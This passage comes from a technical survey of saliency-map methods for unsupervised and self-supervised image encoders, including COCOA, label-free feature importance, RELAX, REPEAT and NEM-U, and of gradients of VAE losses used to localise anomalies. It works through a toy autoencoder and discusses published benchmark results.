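For one photograph containing an elephant, using 30 images of African elephants as the concept gave a map that covered most of the elephant's body but marked parts of the trunk as negative evidence. With 30 zebra images as the concept, part of the trunk became positive. Brocki and colleagues think the model mistook the trunk's wrinkles for stripes. The map therefore follows the concept and also suggests a specific error in the representation. In another case, the concept "hammer" highlighted the wooden handles of screwdrivers, presumably because most of the example hammers had wooden handles too.

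These are single pictures, but Brocki and colleagues also measured sensitivity to the target on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several objects, using class scores instead of concepts. They blurred pixels in the order given by a map and recorded how well the map predicted changes in one class's logit. They repeated this with the map of another class in the same photograph. The difference between the two results should be large if the maps depend on the class, and zero if they don't. It was 739 for their own method, 681 for Grad-CAM and 540 for Integrated Gradients, but only 3 for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and −11 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's maps were poor even for the right class, so its score is weak evidence of whether they depend on the class.

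The tests did not include Guided Backpropagation or Rectified Gradient, but the spread of the scores suggests that even a well-chosen concept can produce a poor map if the method is unsuitable. An easy way to check a method is to draw maps for two unrelated concepts on the same image.

### Corpus and foil

Lin and colleagues call their version contrastive corpus attribution, or COCOA. The user supplies a corpus, which is a set of images to compare the input with, and a foil, a set to contrast them with. A doctor might use X-rays with abnormalities as the corpus and normal ones as the foil. The target is the input's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil:

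γ(x) = mean over corpus of cos(f(x), f(x_c)) − mean over foil of cos(f(x), f(x_v))

Here f is the encoder, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. Write u(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖ for the scaled representation. Each cosine is then u(x) · u(x_c), and u(x) is a common factor in every term, so

γ(x) = u(x) · [mean over corpus of u(x_c) − mean over foil of u(x_v)]

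This is Lin and colleagues' Proposition 3.3. The bracket is a difference of averages, so COCOA has the same target as a concept saliency map, apart from the scaling to length 1. Scaling the reference images' representations keeps the long ones from dominating the averages.

Scaling the input's own representation has a larger effect on the map. Write d for the bracket, h for f(x) and u for u(x). The weighting vector becomes

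v = (d − (u · d) u) / ‖h‖

The subtraction removes the part of d that points along the representation h, because making h longer without turning it doesn't change any cosine. For the toy-model input with representation (3, 1) and a d that points in the direction (2, 1), the dot-product map is (2, 1, 0) and the cosine map is proportional to (−0.1, 0.3, 0). The first pixel changes from the largest positive influence to a small negative one. The ratio of the first unit to the second is already 3 to 1 in the representation, compared with 2 to 1 in d, so increasing the first pixel would raise the dot product but turn the representation away from d.

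Both maps are valid, but the cosine is the more natural choice for encoders trained with cosine similarity, such as SimCLR, because the length of the representation does not affect their training loss.

Each kind of image in a corpus counts in proportion to its share. If a "dog" corpus has 90 Labradors and 10 poodles, similarity to Labradors gets 90% of the weight in the target. The foil can be a random sample of the training images, and Lin and colleagues use 1,500. By their formula, about 1,060 are enough to estimate the average similarity to within 0.05 with 99% probability, provided the representations have no negative entries. In their insertion and deletion tests, a corpus and a foil together nearly always performed better than a corpus alone.

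### Two uses of COCOA

Lin and colleagues used COCOA to study how SimCLR responds to altered images. The corpus contained only the original photograph, and the foil contained 1,500 random images. The map shows which parts of an altered copy keep it similar to the original. They computed it with RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives high values to pixels that tend to be visible when the target is high. RISE uses no gradients, so it avoids the problems of Guided Backpropagation.

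In a photograph of an English springer spaniel, the maps marked the dog's face after the image was flipped, cropped, greyed or recoloured. SimCLR's training uses all of these changes, and a classifier on top of the encoder still recognised the breed. When the photograph was rotated by 90 degrees, which the training doesn't include, the classifier predicted "llama" and the map marked the dog's body. In a picture of a French horn, the maps marked the piping. When Lin and colleagues cut the piping out, the classifier misclassified the picture and the map marked only the player's face.

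They call the marked regions "class-preserving". The horn example best supports this label, because removing the region changed the classification. In the other cases, the map explains similarity to one photograph, but the classifier may rely on different pixels.

In the second application, the user doesn't need any reference images. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it can compare a picture's representation with that of a text. A caption such as "This is a photo of a zebra" can therefore serve as the corpus and another as the foil. Lin and colleagues could pick out a bee rather than a flower, a mountain rather than clouds, and clouds rather than a mountain. With captions for 100 everyday classes as the foil, they could locate the zebras in a photograph using either "zebra" or "stripes". They showed only a few examples and judged them by eye.

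People also use CLIP as a classifier by writing a caption for each class and choosing the caption most similar to the picture. In this use, "bee rather than flower" is an ordinary contrast between two classes, except that the user writes the list of classes after training.

### Rescaled units

Both methods cope with rotations of the representation, but not with the rescaling that a plain autoencoder's loss also permits. Suppose the encoder in the toy model multiplies its second unit by 10 and the decoder divides it by 10. The group averages become (5, 30) and (3, 20), so the concept vector is (2, 10). The second unit's derivative with respect to the second pixel has also grown from 1 to 10. The map is

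2 × (1, 0, 0) + 10 × (0, 10, 0) = (2, 100, 0)

instead of (2, 1, 0). The factor of 10 enters twice, once through the averages and once through the Jacobian, and the eyelids now appear 50 times as important as the lips. COCOA's cosines change under rescaling too.

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic method for separating two groups, gives a direction without this problem. It divides out the spread within the groups:

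w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations within the groups. If an invertible matrix G changes the representation from h to Gh, the difference of averages becomes G(μ₊ − μ₋) and the covariance becomes GΣGᵀ. The new direction is therefore (Gᵀ)⁻¹w, and since the Jacobian becomes GJ, the map is

wᵀG⁻¹GJ = wᵀJ

which is the original map. In the example, let both units have a variance of 1 within each group and no correlation. The Fisher direction is (2, 1) before the change. Afterwards the second unit has a variance of 100, so the direction is (2, 10/100) = (2, 0.1), and the map is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 10, 0) = (2, 1, 0).

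Dividing by the spread can also help with correlated attributes. If the variance within each group were 0.1 for the lip unit and 1 for the eyelid unit, the Fisher direction would be (20, 1), and the eyelids would almost disappear from the lipstick map.

The drawback is that a representation with 400 units has a covariance matrix with 80,200 different entries, too many to determine from a few dozen examples. Unlabelled images can provide the missing data, because the covariance of all the images together gives the same direction as the within-group covariance, up to scale. But inverting the matrix also magnifies directions in which the images hardly vary, and errors in the averages matter most there. Elisha and colleagues prefer the plain difference of averages for a related reason, citing earlier evidence that it is more robust than directions from trained classifiers such as support vector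 machines.

The plain difference is probably good enough for VAEs and contrastive encoders, because their losses discourage rescaling. A plain autoencoder seems to need the Fisher direction or some other correction for scale.

### Have the labels come back?

Using concepts or reference images supplied by the user arguably only postpones the labelling. The user sorts images into groups, the difference between the groups' averages acts as a classifier, and the map explains that classifier. Every image in CelebA came with labels, so calling the result an explanation without classes is an exaggeration. ConEx sorts its own images, but only with the help of models trained on captions.

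A classifier computes the dog score and bases its answer on it, whereas an autoencoder never computes the concept score. However, adding the concept vector changes the decoded smile, which shows that the decoder uses that direction. An encoder without a decoder can't be checked this way.

A model trained with labels may still need an added classifier. Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push other images away, but the encoder outputs a representation and no class scores. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* points out that Grad-CAM then has no logit to differentiate. The study froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using the labels again.

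The study compared encoders trained with cross-entropy, a supervised contrastive loss and a triplet loss, which compares each image with one from its own class and one from another. It used five training runs per loss on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the Grad-CAM results for CIFAR-10 first, then ImageNet.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
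|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 95.3% / 89.2% | 94.8% / 85.9% | 94.7% / 82.6% |
| Faithfulness score when removing the top-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.19 |
| Similarity of maps before and after adding slight noise (higher is better) | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.39 |
| Similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) | 0.003 / 0.20 | 0.006 / 0.34 | 0.001 / 0.28 |

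The supervised contrastive loss gave more faithful and more stable maps than cross-entropy, but on ImageNet its maps depended less on the class. According to the study, the gain in faithfulness may come from how these encoders handle damaged images rather than from better maps. The lower accuracy on ImageNet also makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The study calls its results on whether the maps mark the object inconclusive because their standard deviations are large. On ImageNet, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the object in 84% of images with cross-entropy, 85% with the supervised contrastive loss and 67% with the triplet loss. The standard deviation reported for cross-entropy is 0.37, which is the variation between images for any yes-or-no measure with an average of 0.84 (√(0.84 × 0.16) ≈ 0.37). If the test set has at least a few hundred images, the averages are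 much more certain than that, so the triplet loss probably did perform worse.

The added classifier may not have been necessary. It is linear and takes the average of each feature map as input, so Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is the classifier's weight for it, up to a constant. A concept vector computed from the same averages could replace the classifier without any training. Elisha and colleagues locate a concept similarly, weighting the feature maps by the concept vector and setting negative values to zero.

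Training labels must cover a large dataset and a fixed list of classes, but a few examples can define a concept, and the user can choose them after training. Lin and colleagues report that a corpus of one image can work well and that results hardly change beyond 20 images. Brocki and colleagues used ten pictures of stripes from outside ImageNet, and their map marked the body of a zebra but not that of a cheetah.

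The concept can also be one that the model was never trained to label. Lin and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its logits can only be used to explain those ten classes, but a user could collect images of an eleventh class and compare their representations with those of other images.

The number of examples needed depends on the encoder. Suppose a VAE has 400 independent latent units with a variance of 1, as its prior assumes. The averages of two random groups of ten images would then be about √(400 × 2/10) ≈ 8.9 apart by chance. If half of all images share an attribute, the averages of the images with and without it can be at most 2 apart, since a larger gap would make the variance in that direction exceed 1. With ten images per group, the concept vector would therefore consist mostly of accidental features of those images. With 2,000 per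 group, the chance distance falls to about 0.6. Real encoders should do better, because many units carry little information and contrastive training places similar images close together. Still, ten smiling faces may not be enough for a VAE, even though ten pictures of stripes are enough for DINO.

According to Lin and colleagues, the model must have learned something about the corpus, and more examples cannot remove this limit. If it hasn't, the method still returns a map. A simple check, suggested by the histograms from the black-square experiment, is to compute the concept score for new images with and without the attribute and draw maps only if the two groups separate.

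## Can an input's own representation serve as the target?

Reference images define a target only if the user already knows what to compare the input with. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this by comparing the input with itself, and call the result label-free feature importance. The method has three steps:

1. Encode the image x and store its representation f(x).
2. Define the target g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′), the inner product of the stored representation with that of a changed image x′.
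3. Apply a saliency method to g at x′ = x, treating f(x) as a constant.

The weighting vector is v = f(x), so each latent unit is weighted by its own value. Crabbé and van der Schaar derived this from their probability-weighted mix of class maps by replacing the class probabilities with latent units. They argue that the weights still make sense for ReLU and sigmoid units, even though their values aren't probabilities, because an inactive unit has a value of zero and drops out, while the most active units get the most weight.

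In the three-pixel autoencoder, the input (3, 1, 5) has the representation (3, 1). The target is therefore g(x′) = 3x₁′ + x₂′, and its gradient is the map (3, 1, 0).

### What the inner product guarantees

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove two properties. The first concerns saliency methods that, like Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning that the values in the map add up to g(x) − a₀, where a₀ is a constant that depends on the baseline. For the label-free target, g(x) = f(x) · f(x) = ‖f(x)‖², so

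sum of the map = ‖f(x)‖² − a₀

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (9, 1, 0) in the example. These values add up to 10, which is 3² + 1², and a₀ is zero because the representation of a black image is (0, 0). The plain gradient isn't complete, and its values add up to 4.

The other property is that rotating the representation leaves the map unchanged. If R is a rotation or reflection, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, and the target for the rotated encoder is

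(Rf(x)) · (Rf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

This is the same function of x′ as before, so it has the same gradient. After the 45° rotation in the example, the representation is about (2.83, −1.41) and the unit maps are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Their sum, weighted by the representation's values, is again (3, 1, 0). The proof also covers sign flips, which changed the map when the target was the sum of a VAE's latent means.

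It doesn't cover the rescaling that distorted the concept maps. With the second unit multiplied by 10, the representation becomes (3, 10) and the map becomes

3 × (1, 0, 0) + 10 × (0, 10, 0) = (3, 100, 0)

Adding a constant is also a problem. If the encoder adds 10 to the second unit and the decoder subtracts it, the map becomes (3, 11, 0). Both problems mainly affect plain autoencoders, whose loss permits these changes.

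### What does the plain gradient measure?

By the chain rule, the gradient of the label-free target is

f(x)ᵀJ = ½ ∇‖f(x)‖²

The factor ½ appears because both copies of f vary in the squared norm, whereas one is fixed in the target. The map therefore shows which pixels make the representation longer.

For ReLU units, a longer representation means more activity. Length is harder to interpret for a VAE, because zero is a latent unit's average value and not a sign that something is absent. If a unit encodes head angle and is zero for a face looking straight ahead, it has no weight for that face, and the pixels that determine the angle can disappear from the map. The same happens in the three-pixel example. For the input (3, 0, 5), the map is (3, 0, 0), although the second pixel changes the representation as fast as the first. The column lengths of the Jacobian, (1, 1, 0), avoid this problem.

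The length of the representation is also a doubtful target for encoders trained with cosine similarity, because their loss does not depend on it. The map can therefore contain a pattern unrelated to that loss, much as a logit map can contain a term common to all classes.

Using cosine similarity as the target removes the effect of the representation's length, but the plain gradient is then zero for every pixel. The similarity between f(x) and f(x′) reaches its maximum of 1 when x′ = x, and a smooth function has zero slope at its maximum.

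Pixels can affect the representation even when the map is blank. In the example, raising the first pixel by 0.1 turns the representation (3, 1) by about 0.01 radians, and raising the second by 0.1 turns it by about 0.03. The cosine of a small angle θ is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so the similarity falls by only about 0.00005 and 0.00045. The gradient is zero because, for small changes, this fall grows with the square of the change. To measure the pixels' effects, one can scale the representation to length 1 and compute the column lengths of its Jacobian, which are 0.1, 0.3 and 0 here.

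### Larger changes to the image

Integrated Gradients and masking methods evaluate the similarity at images other than x, where it is usually below its maximum. In the example, hiding the first pixel changes the representation from (3, 1) to (0, 1), and its cosine with the original falls from 1 to 0.32. Hiding the second pixel changes the representation to (3, 0), and the cosine falls only to 0.95. By this measure the first pixel matters more, although a small change to the second pixel changes the representation's direction faster.

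| Target and method | Original units | Rotated by 45° | Second unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, gradient | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 100, 0) |
| Inner product, Integrated Gradients | (9, 1, 0) | (9, 1, 0) | (9, 100, 0) |
| Cosine, gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cosine, drop when the pixel is hidden | (0.68, 0.05, 0) | (0.68, 0.05, 0) | (0.04, 0.71, 0) |

Integrated Gradients can still fail with the cosine if the baseline is black. Darkening every pixel of the example by the same factor shortens the representation without changing its direction, so the cosine stays at 1 along the path and the map is blank. The same happens in any ReLU network without constant terms, because scaling its input by a positive factor scales its output equally. Most real encoders have constant terms, so they need not fail this way. Lin and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients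 to the cosine for three real encoders, and on SimCLR the maps ranked pixels clearly better than chance.

### RELAX

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, adapt the random masks of RISE to representations. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells that are on or off at random, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the image. RELAX multiplies the image by the mask, encodes the result, and computes its cosine similarity s with the original representation. The importance of pixel (i, j) is the average over N masks of the similarity times the mask's value at that pixel:

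R_ij = (1/N) Σ_n s_n M_ij(n)

As in RISE, a pixel scores high if the target tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose cosine similarity because many self-supervised encoders use it in training, it has no settings to tune, and earlier work suggests that a representation's direction encodes most of its meaning. RELAX needs no gradients, so it also works for image descriptors that aren't neural networks.

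They use 3,000 masks and say that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 99%. However, their formula requires N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) for an error below t with probability 1 − δ, which comes to about 26,500 masks. With 3,000 masks, the formula only guarantees an error below 0.03 at the same probability. This is a worst-case bound, so actual errors are probably smaller, but an error of 0.03 could matter if different pixels have similar values.

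They often are, because even irrelevant pixels get a substantial score. Only the differences between pixels are informative. Suppose each pixel in the three-pixel example is visible half the time, and the similarity counts as zero when both relevant pixels are hidden. The average similarity when a given pixel is visible is then 0.97 for the first pixel, 0.66 for the second and 0.57 for the third, which the encoder ignores. The formula above halves all three values.

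Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two photo collections with annotated objects. For a SimCLR encoder on VOC, the highest value in the RELAX map fell on an object in 68.7% of images, compared with 59.9% for a gradient map. They averaged the maps of all the latent units to get the gradient map, which amounts to using the sum of the units as the target, so the gradient map doesn't test the label-free target.

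In a user study, 13 people each chose their preferred map for ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, a filtered version of it 29, and three gradient methods 21 together. Some participants said they preferred RELAX because it marked whole objects, while the gradient maps marked edges. Maps that mark whole objects may be easier to read, but people can't tell by looking at them whether the encoder depends on edges or on whole objects.

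### How certain is a RELAX map?

RELAX also returns an uncertainty for each pixel, which is the variance of the similarity over the masks that leave the pixel visible. The filtered version, U-RELAX, sets pixels with high uncertainty to zero.

In the three-pixel example, the standard deviations of these similarities are 0.03, 0.34 and 0.42. The third pixel has the highest uncertainty, although it has no effect. The similarity varies because the masks hide other pixels, so using more masks would not reduce the variance. When an important pixel is visible, the similarity stays high and varies little. This may be why the maps of Wickstrøm and colleagues show low uncertainty on prominent birds and elephants and higher uncertainty elsewhere.

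*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) objects that RELAX's variance doesn't show whether a pixel is certainly important. Suppose pixels count as important if they score above 2. Scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both safely above that threshold, but RELAX would call the second uncertain.

REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with new masks and, in each map, marks the pixels that score above that map's average. If a pixel is important with probability p, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). The uncertainty is zero if all the runs agree and highest if half of them mark the pixel.

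However, the method multiplies each mark by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map before it averages the runs to estimate p. A pixel that every run marks at 80% of the highest score therefore gets p = 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.16, although the runs agree completely. The threshold also has a drawback, because any map that isn't perfectly flat has some pixels above its average, even if the encoder has learned nothing about the image.

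The main tests compare the uncertainty maps of REPEAT and RELAX for a ResNet-50 classifier's representation of VOC images:

| Test | RELAX | REPEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rise in the map's entropy when the network's weights are random (higher is better) | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| AUROC for telling satellite images from VOC photographs, assuming satellite images are more uncertain | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Entropy of the map (lower is better) | 10.82 | 9.97 |

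An AUROC of 0 means RELAX separates the two kinds of images perfectly but in the wrong order, with lower uncertainty for the satellite images. Treating lower uncertainty as the sign of a satellite image would make it a perfect detector, but a user would need some satellite images to discover this. The entropy is a more serious problem for RELAX. If the maps have 224 by 224 pixels, as in the original RELAX experiments, the highest possible entropy is ln(50,176) ≈ 10.82. RELAX's uncertainty map is therefore almost flat, and a colour scale running from its lowest value to its highest would exaggerate small differences.

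### NEM-U

Because RELAX runs the encoder thousands of times, it takes about two seconds per image on a fast graphics card. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network to produce the mask in one pass. Its design is based on the U-Net, a network for outlining objects whose decoder receives information from several layers of an encoder. The model to be explained serves as the encoder and stays fixed, while a new decoder with 9 to 10 million parameters learns to output a mask.

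The training loss rewards masks that are small and keep the masked image's representation close to that of the original image. Møller and colleagues also describe a penalty for masks whose kept and discarded parts of the image have similar representations, which is meant to discourage cutting an object in half.

The loss they print appears to do the opposite. Written out, and leaving aside the term for the size of the mask, it is

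−(1.5 + cos(kept, discarded)) × cos(original, kept)

When the kept part resembles the original, this expression falls as the kept and discarded parts become more alike, so minimising it favours similarity between them. The expression may be a misprint, but anyone who implements the method should check the sign.

The table shows results for a SimCLR encoder on VOC. If the object boxes contain N pixels, relevance rank is the share of the N top-ranked pixels that lie inside the boxes. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total value inside the boxes. The times are averages over several encoders.

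| Method | Relevance rank | Relevance mass | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, plain gradient | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.007 |
| Label-free, Gradient SHAP | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.011 |
| Label-free, Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.536 | 0.072 |
| RELAX | 0.709 | 0.612 | 2.048 |
| NEM-U | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.002 |

RELAX scored best on rank and NEM-U best on mass for all four encoders and both datasets. Møller and colleagues point out that NEM-U is designed to select a set of pixels, not rank them, which lowers its relevance rank score. However, a map can score well on both measures by covering objects, even if it doesn't describe the encoder well. Møller and colleagues also tested how well maps of a classifier's representation predicted the effect of pixels on the classifier's output. Integrated Gradients (0.512) scored higher than RELAX (0.463) on this test, and NEM-U scored highest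 (0.568).

In another of their tests, NEM-U masks for SimCLR on VOC kept about 21% of the image. The representation of the kept part had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original, and that of the discarded part had 0.93. Either part alone was enough to approximately preserve the representation. For DINO, the similarities were 0.93 for the kept part and 0.68 for the rest, so its masks came closer to marking the pixels needed to preserve the representation.

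The mask also depends on the images used to train the decoder. For each encoder, Møller and colleagues trained one decoder on 2,501 VOC images and another on 10,000 COCO images, and the masks on COCO tended to be denser. They recommend the method for users who need many explanations, because the decoder must be trained first.

### Comparing encoders trained on different tasks

Any encoder can be given a self-similarity target, so saliency maps can be compared even between models that have no outputs in common. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four models of handwritten digits: an autoencoder that reconstructs images, one that removes noise, one that fills in missing parts (inpainting), and a classifier. For the classifier, they used the layer before the output as the representation. They computed label-free Gradient SHAP maps for each model and correlated the maps for each pair of models,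 averaging over five training runs.

| | Reconstruction | Denoising | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.39 | | |
| Inpainting | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar compare these correlations to those between the eye movements of two people looking at the same picture, which tend to be in the same range. They conclude that encoders trained on different tasks rely on different parts of the image, and that classification isn't special, since the classifier's maps differ from the autoencoders' maps about as much as the autoencoders' maps differ from each other.

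The second conclusion follows from the table, at least for these models. Supporting the first would also require the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different starting points, which the table doesn't include. If that correlation were also about 0.4, the differences between tasks would be no larger than those between training runs.

Some of the difference could come from the units' scales. In the three-pixel example, the map is (3, 1, 0) before rescaling and (3, 100, 0) after, and the correlation between the two is −0.16. A low correlation between two plain autoencoders' maps therefore does not necessarily mean that the autoencoders encode different information.

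RELAX avoids some of this by ignoring the overall length of the representation, though not the relative scales of the units. For a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, Wickstrøm and colleagues found that a classifier and SwAV, a self-supervised method based on clustering, used both birds, while SimCLR made little use of the background bird. This is only one picture, but a user could test the difference by removing the background bird and measuring how much each representation changes.

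### Does similarity to oneself answer a useful question?

Lin and colleagues object that similarity to an image's own representation may mean little to a person. People ask why an image resembles pictures of dogs, or why it looks like a dog and not a cat, and a self-similarity map explains neither. They add that a pixel can score highly by moving the representation towards the original from any direction, including from images that look like nothing in particular. For a photograph of a mountain under clouds, the highest and lowest values of the label-free map were spread over both the mountain and the clouds, so the map couldn't show which mattered more.

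Their measurements only partly support the objection. They restored an image's pixels in the order given by a saliency map and averaged the probability that a classifier on top of the encoder assigned to a class. With SimCLR and RISE, the probability of the image's own class averaged 0.396 for self-similarity, 0.456 for COCOA and 0.269 for a random order. Self-similarity thus found many of the pixels that matter for the class without any information about it. For a different class on CIFAR-10, self-similarity averaged 0.039, lower than both a random order (0.070) and COCOA (0.107). This is expected, because the pixels that make an image resemble itself generally don't make it resemble another class.

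Subtracting the average similarity to random images, without choosing a concept, raised the score for the image's own class from 0.396 to 0.424. The gain was smaller with Gradient SHAP, from 0.409 to 0.411. The subtraction also means that the plain gradient of the cosine is no longer blank. The self-similarity term still adds nothing to the gradient, so the map shows only which pixels make the image less like the average image. A person could understand this target, and it needs only a sample of unlabelled images.

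Self-similarity is most useful when the user doesn't know which concepts to ask about. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo et al., 2022) studies a system that helps doctors find similar CT scans of the liver by retrieving the scans whose representations are closest to the query's. With an encoder trained only on ImageNet, two of the five scans retrieved for one query showed no liver, and the RELAX maps marked the spine and rib cage. After self-supervised training on CT scans, all five results for another query contained the liver, but the maps marked the kidneys.

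A concept vector for "liver" might have revealed neither problem. Its map would show which pixels make a scan look like a liver scan, even if the retrieval depended mostly on something else. The self-similarity maps pointed to the spine and the kidneys without anyone choosing them in advance. Over the whole test set, only 5% of the ImageNet encoder's top-ranked pixels lay on the liver, and 16% for the best encoder trained on CT scans.

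For a single retrieved scan, its similarity to the query would be a more direct target, since the system ranks results by that similarity. This is COCOA with one reference image and no foil. If a map highlights the spine, a user can also hide the spine and check whether the system retrieves different scans.

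## Can the training loss or the likelihood serve as the target?

Anyone who trains an unsupervised model has already chosen one number to minimise, the training loss, which needs no labels or reference images. For an autoencoder that minimises only the reconstruction error, neither the loss nor its gradient depends on the coordinates of the representation. The error is also easy to explain, since it measures how badly the model reproduces an image.

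A contrastive encoder's loss depends on how the training program altered each image and on the other images in the batch, so a user would have to fix both before differentiating. Autoencoders don't have this problem, and researchers have used their losses mainly to locate anomalies.

### The gradient of the reconstruction error

Write x̂ for the reconstruction and J for the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder, from input pixels to output pixels. A small change dx in the input changes the reconstruction by J dx. The difference x − x̂ therefore changes by (I − J) dx, where I is the identity matrix, and the gradient of the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is

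2(I − J)ᵀ(x − x̂) = 2(x − x̂) − 2Jᵀ(x − x̂)

The first term on the right is twice the error map, x − x̂, which needs no backward pass. The second term traces the errors back through the network to the input pixels that influenced them. It is an ordinary map vᵀJ with v = −2(x − x̂), so it weights each output pixel in proportion to its error.

In the three-pixel autoencoder, the input (3, 1, 5) has the reconstruction (3, 1, 0), so the error map is (0, 0, 5) and the gradient is (0, 0, 10). Both are nonzero only at the third pixel, which the encoder ignores. The gradient therefore shows what the model fails to reproduce rather than what it encodes. For the input (3, 1, 0), which the autoencoder reproduces perfectly, both are zero at every pixel, although the representation still depends on the first two.

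In this example the gradient is twice the error map, as it is for any linear autoencoder that projects images onto a fixed set of perpendicular directions, because the second term is zero. In other autoencoders the two maps can highlight different pixels. Suppose the three pixels of every training image are equal. The encoder could then keep only the first pixel, and the decoder could copy its value to all three. If a defect changes the first pixel from 1 to 3, the image is (3, 1, 1) and the reconstruction is (3, 3, 3). The error map, (0, −2, −2), marks the two normal pixels and misses the defect. The gradient, (8, −4, −4), is largest at the defect because correcting that one pixel would remove both errors.

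*Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization* (Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar problem in a real model, a VAE trained on pictures of a regular metal grid. When a test picture contained a small area of damage, the VAE reconstructed the whole picture poorly, so the error map couldn't show where the damage was.

### The second term of a VAE's loss

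A VAE's loss also includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term. Differentiating its formula for each latent unit, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), and adding up the results gives

Σ_j [μ_j ∇μ_j + (σ_j − 1/σ_j) ∇σ_j]

The first part weights the map of each latent mean by the mean itself. This is the gradient version of Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free map, with the means as the representation. The second part shows which pixels affect the encoder's uncertainty.

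If the three-pixel autoencoder were a VAE with constant variances, its KL gradient would be (3, 1, 0). With a pixel noise variance of 1, the reconstruction term is half the squared error, and its gradient is (0, 0, 5). The gradient of the whole loss is then (3, 1, 5), where the KL term contributes the values for the two pixels that the model encodes and the reconstruction term contributes the value for the pixel that it ignores. But the designer chooses the noise variance, and if it is 0.01, the reconstruction term is 100 times as large and the gradient becomes (3, 1, 500).

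The negative of the whole loss is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it never exceeds log p(x), the logarithm of the probability density that the VAE assigns to the image. If the ELBO is close to log p(x), the gradient of the loss should approximately show which pixels make the image improbable. This isn't guaranteed, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes.

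### KL and ELBO maps of tumours and defects

Zimmerer, Kohl and colleagues (2018), in *Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained a VAE on MRI scans of healthy brains and used it to mark tumours and strokes. They also trained it to fill in masked squares, to make its representation more informative. Multiplying the error map by the absolute gradient of the KL term gave a pixel AUROC of 0.95 for tumours (the BraTS-2017 dataset) and 0.89 for strokes. Backpropagating the reconstruction term as well did not improve the results.

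They computed the gradients with Guided Backpropagation, which in a classifier produces maps that barely depend on the target. They report finding no such independence in their model, and slightly better results than with plain gradients. Still, some of the success could come from the backward rule rather than the KL term.

Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues compared the two gradients separately in *A Case for the Score* (2019). Zhou, Deng and Wu repeated the comparison on the 2018 edition of the tumour dataset in *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE* (2020). Dehaene and colleagues tried most of the same maps on MVTec-AD, the collection of photographs of damaged objects and surfaces. The table gives the pixel AUROC, averaged over the 15 categories for MVTec-AD.

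| Map | Tumours, Zimmerer and colleagues | Tumours, Zhou and colleagues (256 latent units) | MVTec-AD, Dehaene and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.781 |
| Gradient of the reconstruction term | 0.894 | 0.871 | – |
| Gradient of the KL term | 0.939 | 0.853 | 0.597 |
| Gradient of the whole loss | 0.939 | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| KL gradient × error | – | 0.803 | 0.783 |

The gradient of the whole loss beat the plain error map on tumours in both studies. Part of the gap in the first study comes from smoothing, because Zimmerer and colleagues averaged the gradients over noisy copies of the image and then blurred them. Blurring the error map alone raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.843, so smoothing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

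The gradient of the whole loss scored the same as the KL gradient in the first study, but the same as the gradient of the reconstruction term in the second. This suggests that a different term dominated the sum in each study, as happens in the toy example when the pixel noise changes. The same formula may therefore give mostly a KL map for one VAE and mostly a reconstruction map for another.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders* (Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of latent units, the pixel noise and the image size, and found that the KL gradient and its product with the error map did best in most settings. However, when Zhou and colleagues used the same network architecture with an image size and latent size recommended in the earlier work, the KL gradient no longer did best. They conclude that its robustness depends entirely on the VAE's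 settings and the dataset. Changing the weight of the KL term during training from 0.1 to 10 made little difference. For a VAE with 64 latent units, the gradient of the reconstruction term scored between 0.899 and 0.905.

They also combined the maps by fitting a logistic regression on the plain error and the two gradients, using a tenth of the labelled test data. The combination scored 0.903, slightly below the 0.905 of the reconstruction gradient alone. The KL term seems to have added nothing useful in this model.

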